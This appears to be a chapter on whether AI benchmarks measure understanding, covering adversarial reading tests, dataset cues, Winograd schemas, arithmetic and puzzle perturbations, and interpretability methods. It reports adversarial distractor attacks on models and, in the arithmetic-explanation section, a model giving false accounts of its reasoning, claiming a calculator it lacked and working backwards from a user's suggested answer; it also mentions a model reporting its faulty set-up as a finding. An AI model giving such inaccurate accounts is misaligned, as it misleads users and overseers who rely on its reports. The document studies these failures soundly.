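The test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a string of words in the paragraph. The scores in the headlines were percentages of answers that matched a reference answer exactly. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) shows how this measure lowered the human score. When a question asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which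 counted as a disagreement. The people were online workers who had about 24 seconds and earned a few cents per question. The researchers had collected their answers to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people read.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that systems could score highly on SQuAD with little understanding of the text. In one example, a paragraph about American football states that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence shares many words with the question but does not answer it.

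A program wrote most of these sentences. It first changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, then made up an answer of the right type and joined the two into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each system and kept the most damaging. The average F1 score of 16 systems, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

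Jia and Liang also gave the altered paragraphs to people, whose score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop came from counting the worst result out of five, so that a single careless mistake lowered the score. With one distracting sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the systems lost about 29 points on average. The alteration was therefore fair to readers who understood the paragraph. Jia and Liang did not test the 2018 systems, but their results gave journalists good reason to ask for such a test before announcing that machines could read.

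### Cues in the wording

In another type of benchmark, natural language inference, a system is given two sentences and has to decide whether the second definitely follows from the first, might be true, or is definitely false. To build a large benchmark called SNLI, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write a sentence of each kind. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sentence that follows, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

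The workers fell into habits, some of which probably came from that example. For sentences that followed from the first, they used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose, and for false ones they used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program on the second sentences alone. It got 67% right, even though nobody can properly answer the question without the first sentence. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied benchmark, the program got about 53%.

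The researchers then divided SNLI into items this program had got right and items it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that people had overestimated progress in the field. But a system relying only on the same cues would have failed nearly every item in the second group, so the leading system was also doing something else. It may have been reasoning about the two sentences or using shortcuts that required both.

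*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for shortcuts that rely on comparing the two sentences. One was to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This rule correctly infers "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly infers it from "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training put little pressure on a system to learn anything better.

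McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a collection of 30,000 new sentence pairs. Such rules gave the wrong answer on half of them. Four systems that did well on MultiNLI mostly scored under 10% on that half. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so scores near zero are strong evidence that the systems were applying something like the suspected rules. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, failed every item in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

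Another researcher had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Its errors on HANS therefore did not mean it lacked that ability. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the errors. The systems had learned to ignore sentence structure because they rarely needed it to get the original training examples right.

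Using language models to write test items does not necessarily remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that programs could again predict many of the answers from the second sentence alone.

### An argument turned around

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two assumptions connects them. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the score of people without training. They were suspicious because the questions seemed to require world knowledge that nobody had given BERT. They altered each item by reversing its claim, as in this slightly reworded example.

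| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly is not harmful | Google's monopoly is harmful |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Right assumption | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong assumption | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

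Someone who follows the argument can see why the answer changes. If every other search engine sends its users to Google, people cannot avoid Google by choosing another one, so Google may be a harmful monopoly. A program that picks the assumption containing "not" gets the original question right but the altered version wrong.

In 64% of the original items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. A program that used this cue and otherwise guessed would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT's best run reached 71% when Niven and Kao gave it only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, so it must have used other cues too.

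When the original and altered items are combined, every word in the assumptions appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run on this combined set scored 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for BERT trained on the task's 1,210 examples, but it does not apply to the much larger models that came later.

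### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a test in which each question comes with an altered version. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the example of a trophy that "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". The program has to work out what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The three researchers named such pairs after Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU, who had used one in his thesis.

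The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the first-mentioned object, will be right half the time. The changed word must also not give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They called a good pair "Google-proof" because searching a large body of text would not help much. They argued that a system would have to know that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small to do better than chance.

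At first the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed as hard as its inventors had hoped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which two of the inventors co-wrote, gives the results. Six programs attempted a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems at the only contest, in 2016, and the best got 58%. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of Winograd sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

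The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on thousands of similar sentences. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with each candidate and compare the probabilities. If the model gives "the trophy is too big" a higher probability than "the suitcase is too big" after the first half of the sentence, the program answers "the trophy". Levesque and colleagues had imagined cheating as counting how often two words occur together. A language model uses the whole sentence and can learn much subtler patterns from the many descriptions in its training text of things that do not fit.

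Some items were also easier than intended. About 13.6% of the standard set contained a simple association, such as the one between roofs and repairs in a sentence about a storm. A group led by Yanai Elazar added two more explanations for the high scores: lax marking and answers leaking in from training data. Marking each sentence separately is lax because a program that always chooses the first-mentioned object scores 50%, whereas it scores 0% if it has to get both sentences of a pair right. When the group corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

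Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was a poor measure of common sense. It was easy to mark, but it covered few kinds of everyday knowledge, and a system might use a fact about size to resolve a pronoun but be unable to use the same fact to plan how to pack a suitcase. They also admitted to assuming that a machine would need the same method as a person. That assumption limits what they can conclude, since a system that uses an unfamiliar method may still have common sense.

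In 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the inventors that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not address the problem of understanding. He was right that programs would pass the test without settling whether they understood language. But the techniques were less narrow than he had predicted, because most of the improvement came from general training on text, which also made models better at many other tasks.

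### Arithmetic with changed details

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that became a standard test of reasoning. In 2024 a group at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of them into templates that a program could fill with new names and numbers. A model should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals if it has learned the method, but worse if it has memorised the published problems.

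The group also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such a clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, which the researchers took as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

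The effect of new names and numbers was less certain than many readers supposed. With only 100 original problems, a score of 69% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a statistically significant drop in score for 40% of the models it tested. In one set of results for nine of Google's older Gemma models, the drops ranged from 0.2 to 8.2 points, and none remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. New numbers can also be larger than the old ones, so a model might fail at the calculation rather than the reasoning.

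Stronger models seem to handle irrelevant clauses much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, and only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions contained distractions. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and changes of format. But *GSM-SEM* (2026), whose tests included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, still found measurable drops in performance on altered problems. The largest drops came from combining several kinds of change.

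### Puzzles that get longer

Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reached a much wider audience in June 2025. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

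Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disc puzzle almost every time but began to fail at about 8 discs. The accuracy of every reasoning model in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, fell to nearly zero on each puzzle as the puzzle got larger. Close to that point, the models' written reasoning got shorter, although they had plenty of room for more. Providing the method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

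Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days, in a comment that credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest error it found was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river without leaving anyone with the wrong companions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the automatic marking gave models zero for not solving it. The objection is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, where a solution of 11 moves exists. Shojaee and colleagues thought that longer versions of the puzzle might be rare on the web, so models might have seen few of them in training.

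Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answers. Lawsen conceded that the limit of 64,000 tokens could not explain failures at 8 or 9 discs, since it leaves room for 12 at about ten tokens a move. But some answers cut the list of moves short and included the explanation "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. There were few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

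A simpler explanation is that small mistakes add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time. If one wrong move spoils the answer, it will solve the 5-disc puzzle 86% of the time, the 8-disc puzzle 28% of the time and the 10-disc puzzle less than 1% of the time, even though its grasp of the method never changes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a version with randomly labelled discs, which rules out a memorised list of moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the required list of moves got longer, and the decline matched a formula for accumulating random errors.

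Although a constant error rate does not predict that models in the original study would write less working on harder puzzles, or that Claude would make its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, it does fit the finding that telling models the method did not help them. It fits that finding better than a barrier to reasoning does, since a model that already knows the method gains little from being told it. Failing to catch and repair a slip is also a weakness, because the working definition of understanding includes noticing when something does not fit. *LEAD* (2026) studies that weakness directly. It gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle, and compares writing the whole solution at once with making one move at a time from the current position.

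### Right definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) changed what the model had to do with a concept, rather than the details of a question as in the tests above. In its best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme, then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, the researchers found that models usually defined a concept correctly but often failed to recognise or produce examples of it.

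"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" names the pattern after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper argues that an examiner can test people with a few key questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and those questions catch nearly all of them. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, so an exam that shows which students understand it may not show which models do.

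Students also memorise definitions they can't use, as Turing's examiner knew, so people and models differ in degree. The results also come from models that are now more than a year old. Newer models still seem to have the gap, since GPT-6 Astra designed and ran an experiment but reported its own faulty set-up as a finding. That is a single case on a much harder task, so it does not show how often current models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

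### Questions the model has seen before

Language models are trained on text from the web, where benchmarks are often posted too. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. A model may then answer correctly because it was trained on the answer. Levesque and colleagues anticipated this problem and said their sentences were Google-proof only as long as nobody had posted the answers.

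Carelessness with datasets can also cause contamination. Kocijan and colleagues report that six examples from a collection often used to train systems for the Winograd challenge reappeared in very similar form in the test. The training data for another version of the task overlapped much more with the standard set.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, so they have to infer contamination from scores. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 questions, which suggests they were easier, but models did worse. One explanation is that more of the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. The evidence is suggestive at best, because different students took the two exams and each has only 30 questions.

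Writing new questions is a better check. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on them than on the originals, while the leading models did about equally well on both. A high score on a published test therefore does not prove memorisation, even when the model has probably seen the test. However, new questions do not stay new for long. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd sentences, kept 60 of them unpublished for this reason, and *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends generating arithmetic variations that have never been public.

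### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark can be free of both cues and contamination and still measure something other than its name suggests. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the intended ability its construct validity. SQuAD had low construct validity as a test of reading because every answer was a phrase in a short paragraph. Systems never had to combine information from several pages or notice irony. SQuAD was a much better test of finding the phrase that answers a question.

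*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles about benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". It includes a checklist for building benchmarks. Following such a procedure for the Winograd challenge would have meant defining common sense, listing the kinds of knowledge it includes and showing that the test sentences covered them. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the collection hardly touched on crafts or farming and had only one item about what people know of each other's beliefs.

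Researchers can also check validity by comparing scores on different tests. Two arithmetic tests should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. An arithmetic test and a test of tact should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two tests may rank models in the same order even if they measure different abilities.

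### Why people should take the altered test too

Changing a question can make it harder even for someone who has the ability. In the formula, *a* then falls along with *s*, and a failure on the altered question is weaker evidence about the system. Giving the same altered questions to people is the surest way to check for this. Jia and Liang did so, and their result is convincing because human scores dropped only slightly. GSM-Symbolic reports the 65% drop without a matching figure for people.

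That figure matters because people also struggle to ignore irrelevant information in arithmetic problems. Around 1980, researchers at an institute for mathematics teaching in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 used the numbers to calculate an age. Nobody concluded that the children were unable to reason. School problems usually include only numbers that are needed, and pupils learn to rely on that. A reader of the kiwi problem may likewise assume that the small kiwis should be left out, because the problem would otherwise have no reason to mention them.

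Some failures may come from the question itself. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* reports an experiment in which a model tried each problem by three methods. On some problems, such as number 45, all three methods failed in the same way. The paper suggests giving those problems to people to see whether the model or the wording was at fault. A human control would also have helped with the Tower of Hanoi, since few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake.

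A comparison between people and models is fair only if both take the test under similar conditions. The SQuAD workers were in a hurry and badly paid, which made the systems look better. In the experiments on nested grammar, only the people had practised, which made the models look worse. Comparing how far each group's score falls is also more informative than comparing the final scores, because the groups may start from different levels.

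If people fail an altered question as often as a model does, the failure isn't evidence that the model lacks something people have. It can still be a good reason not to rely on the model for that kind of question. Researchers can learn more by warning both people and models about irrelevant details and testing them again. A pupil who understands subtraction should stop subtracting the small kiwis once a teacher explains that some details may not matter. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues tried this with language models, using arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant sentences. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information improved their scores.

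## Looking inside the system

Altering a test question exposes a shortcut only if researchers have already guessed what the shortcut might be. If they can read the program itself, as they can with ELIZA's script, they may not have to guess. But programmers choose the names in their code, and those names can mislead readers just as fluent replies can mislead users.

### McDermott's renaming test

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they were meant to reproduce. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was supposed to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it carried out some part of understanding.

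This invented program records how the characters in a story feel:

```
UNDERSTAND(story):
    for each sentence in story:
        if sentence contains a NAME and an EMOTION:
            add (NAME, FEELS, EMOTION) to BELIEFS
```

Here is the same program after renaming:

```
G0034(a):
    for each b in a:
        if b contains a G0035 and a G0036:
            add (G0035, G0037, G0036) to G0038
```

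A computer would do the same thing with either version. The second makes it easier to see that the program looks for a word from each of two lists and copies the pair to a third. The program would record that Anna is sad after reading "Anna was not sad" or "Anna tripped over a sad clown". Someone reading the first version might not think to check, because the word UNDERSTAND suggests that the programmer has dealt with such cases.

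McDermott applied the test to semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links join labelled ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* reproduces an example in which an IS-A link joins HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the diagram "looks much more dubious", because only the label had anything to do with states of mind. McDermott also thought that the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous 1950s program, had caused needless excitement, and he suggested calling it "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

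The renaming test is limited because it removes only the evidence that came from the names. SHRDLU would still have moved the right blocks if Winograd had given every procedure a meaningless name. Readers make the opposite mistake if they conclude that a program has no ability because its renamed code looks dull, since code that sorts a list correctly also looks dull.

McDermott had two other complaints, which Paine (2009) summarises in an article that borrows the paper's title. One was about the belief that researchers would solve their problems if the parts of a program could communicate in English. English leaves a great deal for the listener to work out. If a barn burned down and somebody rebuilt it, "the barn" may mean either building, and a program needs a way to represent the difference. The other complaint was about papers which admitted that only a preliminary version of the program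 existed. These papers listed the faults of version I and then described version II, which would correct them, as though it were already finished, which discouraged anyone else from building it. McDermott wanted researchers to publish careful accounts of failures instead. The paper ends by conceding that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

### Stories that went wrong

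James Meehan, a student in the Yale group that built SAM, published the kind of failures McDermott wanted. His program TALE-SPIN, which he described in 1976, wrote short animal fables. It gave each character a goal, such as finding food, planned how to reach it, and simulated what happened. A separate component turned some of the events into English.

In one TALE-SPIN story, Joe Bear is hungry and asks Irving Bird where he can find honey. Irving tells him about a beehive in an oak tree, and Joe threatens to hit Irving unless he answers. Nothing in the program connected beehives with honey, so it did not count Irving's reply as an answer. After Meehan made the program accept such replies, Joe walked to the tree and ate the beehive. In another story, Henry Ant falls into a river and gravity drowns. The program represented falling as gravity moving Henry into the water, and one of its rules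 put anyone who moves a thing in the same place as the thing, so gravity ended up in the river too. Henry had a friend who could rescue him, but gravity could not get out because it had no friends, legs or wings in the program.

Meehan could trace each mistake to a missing fact or a rule that was too general. A successful story would not have revealed these gaps. If Joe had asked for honey and Irving had said "There is honey in the oak tree", readers would have assumed that both animals knew where honey comes from.

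TALE-SPIN's prose also hid some of what the program could do. In *Expressive Processing* (2009), the media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin pointed out that the program tracked affection, trust and dominance between characters, and used these to work out how one character would probably respond to another's request. A character might reject several plans before the reader saw it do anything. Almost none of this appeared in the flat sentences of the finished story. Wardrip-Fruin called this the Tale-Spin effect and contrasted it with the ELIZA effect, since ELIZA looked more complex than it was. McDermott would have objected to the label "trust", but changing the variable's value could change what a character did.

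### Descriptions prepared in advance

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that AI researchers were often doing a crucial part of a program's work before it started. Their examples included the Structure-Mapping Engine, which produced the analogy between heat and water that Hofstadter criticised. Its builders described each situation in a formal notation. In one description, the pressure is greater in a beaker than in a vial, water flows from the beaker to the vial, and the difference in pressure causes the flow. In the other, coffee has a higher temperature than an ice cube, and heat flows from the coffee to the ice along a metal bar. The program lined up the matching statements and proposed that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat.

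That conclusion is correct, and the second description did not include it. But the builders had selected a handful of facts from everything one could say about a cup of coffee. They had also used the label FLOW for both water and heat. The program matched relations only if they had the same name, so it would have missed the match if the builders had written CONDUCTION for heat. Chalmers and his colleagues thought that people find an analogy mostly by seeing two situations in terms that make them comparable, and here the builders had already done that for the program.

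The builders of the Structure-Mapping Engine replied in 1998 that researchers can study how descriptions are matched separately from how people form them, and that in some of their work other programs had supplied the descriptions. This is a good defence of the program as a theory of matching, but it does not support the claim that the program discovered that heat is like water. The objection applies less to language models, since users give them ordinary text that nobody has arranged to suit the answer.

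### How to examine a neural network

Nobody names the parts of a neural network, so there are no suggestive names to replace with a label like G0034. Researchers can record every number the network calculates, but the record doesn't explain what the numbers do. For a single token, one layer of a language model may produce several thousand of these numbers, called activations. Researchers have developed three main ways of finding out what the activations do.

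The simplest method is probing, in which a researcher trains a small program, the probe, to predict some fact from the network's activations alone. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on Othello-GPT, the network that learned the board game from lists of moves. Their probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network, so the information came from training and not just from the probe. They needed a fairly complicated probe, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that a much simpler one worked if it was trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". The network predicted moves for both players, so whose turn it was mattered more than colour. A researcher who had tried only the simple probe for colour might have concluded that the network did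 not clearly represent the board.

Researchers also alter a network's internal state to check that it uses the information. Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Some of the altered boards were positions that cannot arise in a real game, and the network still predicted moves that were legal on them. Memorised sequences alone could not explain this, because no real game reaches those positions.

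Probing requires a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for recurring patterns, called features, in the activations of the first. It starts from the hypothesis that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. If *h* is the list of activations, the autoencoder tries to rebuild it as a sum

*ĥ* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … ,

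where each *d* is a direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature. Training reduces

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(|*f*<sub>1</sub>| + |*f*<sub>2</sub>| + …).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty for using many features at once. The number *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. As a result, each token usually activates only a small number of features from a dictionary that may hold millions.

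Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

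Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum activation does not show what it does at ordinary strength. Sparse autoencoders can also split one concept among several features or pick up accidental statistical patterns. Researchers have trained them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores were often too similar to distinguish these networks from trained ones. Convincing evidence for a feature must therefore include the effects of changing it.

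### A sum and its explanation

Tracing a circuit means following how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports results for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model used the state to find the capital, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer.

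The researchers also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, using something like a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5. This differs from the method children learn at school, which starts with the last column and carries the 1. Both methods combine memory with calculation, since a pupil also has to remember that 6 and 9 make 15.

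When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add, but it is not what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sum. Unlike MYCIN, a language model may have no record of its steps to consult when it explains an answer.

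People also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. The shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and denied that position had affected it. A model's wrong account of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks understanding, but it is a good reason not to treat the model's accounts as evidence of how it reached its answers.

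Written reasoning before an answer can be misleading in the same way, although it is sometimes accurate. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the features showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its text said. According to a longer paper by Anthropic, when the model was asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. If the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it and presented the steps as though they had led to that answer. Someone who had not seen the features could find all three texts equally competent.

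Other researchers have described arithmetic in other models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represented numbers along a helix, which records both their size and their position in repeating cycles. The company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. These accounts may differ because the models do, or because they describe the same sort of computation at different levels of detail.

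The Anthropic results cover a few simple tasks. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and in 2025 a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. To change an answer, the researchers also had to push many features well beyond their usual values. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

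### Orbits without Newton's law

A network may predict very accurately and still miss the principle that a physicist would want it to find. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a network trained on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted where the planets would go next almost perfectly. Newton explained such paths with a single law, which gives the force between two bodies as

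*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

where the *m*s are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little more to predict the forces, reasoning that a network which already relied on Newton's law would learn this easily and apply it correctly to new systems. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit those predictions. It produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense.

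The network had learned something that worked for the task it was trained on but did not carry over to a closely related one. In this it resembled Kepler more than Newton. Kepler described the shapes and timing of orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so he clearly understood something about planets. But an engineer needs Newton's laws to calculate how hard a rocket has to push.

Vafa's test is indirect, because the network might have had information that the extra training failed to use. The result also concerns a network trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes Newton's law, and it can apply the law to a textbook problem.

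The same researchers gave networks trained on Othello a similar test, asking for the whole board. When a network's answer was wrong, it often still allowed the same next moves as the correct board. Such a network may track the position mainly in the detail needed to choose a legal move. This does not overturn Li's result, but a representation good enough to predict moves may be less complete than the word "board" suggests.

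### Whether an internal model is understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think findings like these make it untenable to say that language models only match surface patterns. In their view, understanding means grasping how things are connected, and researchers can now find the connections inside a network. The bridge feature connects many descriptions of one object, and links such as the one from Texas to Austin connect facts about the world.

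For their third level, the grasp of a principle, their best evidence is a change called grokking. Some networks memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that did this with sums in which the numbers wrap around after 112, much as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. They had trained it on 30% of the possible sums. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using rules from trigonometry such as

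cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

This method works for any pair of numbers, including the 70% of pairs the network had never seen. The network had gone from something like Millière and Rathkopf's table of memorised sums to a general method, and inspection showed what had changed. Inspection also reduces *s* in the formula for a passed test, because researchers who have seen the method can work out which questions it will get right.

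One objection is that any system that predicts data well will contain quantities that vary with whatever produced the data, so finding such a quantity proves little. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a genuine representation must also help cause the system's successes, and interventions can test whether it does. Yet the metal strip in a thermostat varies with the temperature and causes the furnace to switch on. McCarthy would say that it has beliefs about heat, but few others would. A language model differs from a thermostat in how many connections it has and how flexibly it uses them, and studying one feature at a time cannot establish that difference.

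None of these findings would refute Searle's argument, which applied to every program however it worked inside. But they matter under the working definition of understanding, because a system that works out a board position or a sum can handle cases that were not in its training data.

A more practical objection is that a model can have a good representation of a subject and still use a shortcut to answer a particular question. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models contain simple mechanisms alongside sophisticated ones. BERT failed in this way on McCoy's sentence pairs. If researchers found a representation of contract law in a model, they would still have to trace its answer about a particular contract to assure a lawyer that the model had used that representation.

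### Naming the parts of a network

Researchers have to name what they find in a network, and wishful mnemonics can return in those names, as in Anthropic's account of made-up answers. By default, a set of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes the model reply that it lacks enough information. When a question concerns somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features labelled "known answer" suppress this default and the model answers. When Anthropic strengthened these features while asking which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played, the model named a seemingly random sport.

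We can apply McDermott's test by renaming "known answer" G0034 and "can't answer" G0035. The experiment still supports the claim that raising G0034 lowers G0035 and makes an invented answer more likely. The word "known" is less well supported. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, and some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. "Familiar name" might have been a more accurate label. Activating the features for unknown names also failed to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, although their label would lead one to expect a refusal.

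Labels for single neurons, the units that make up a network, have been even more uncertain. In an early image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to study features instead, since a neuron that responds to unrelated things is hard to label. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If two directions overlap by a tenth, a strength of 10 on one adds a false reading of 1 to the other. This interference does little harm if the two concepts rarely occur together.

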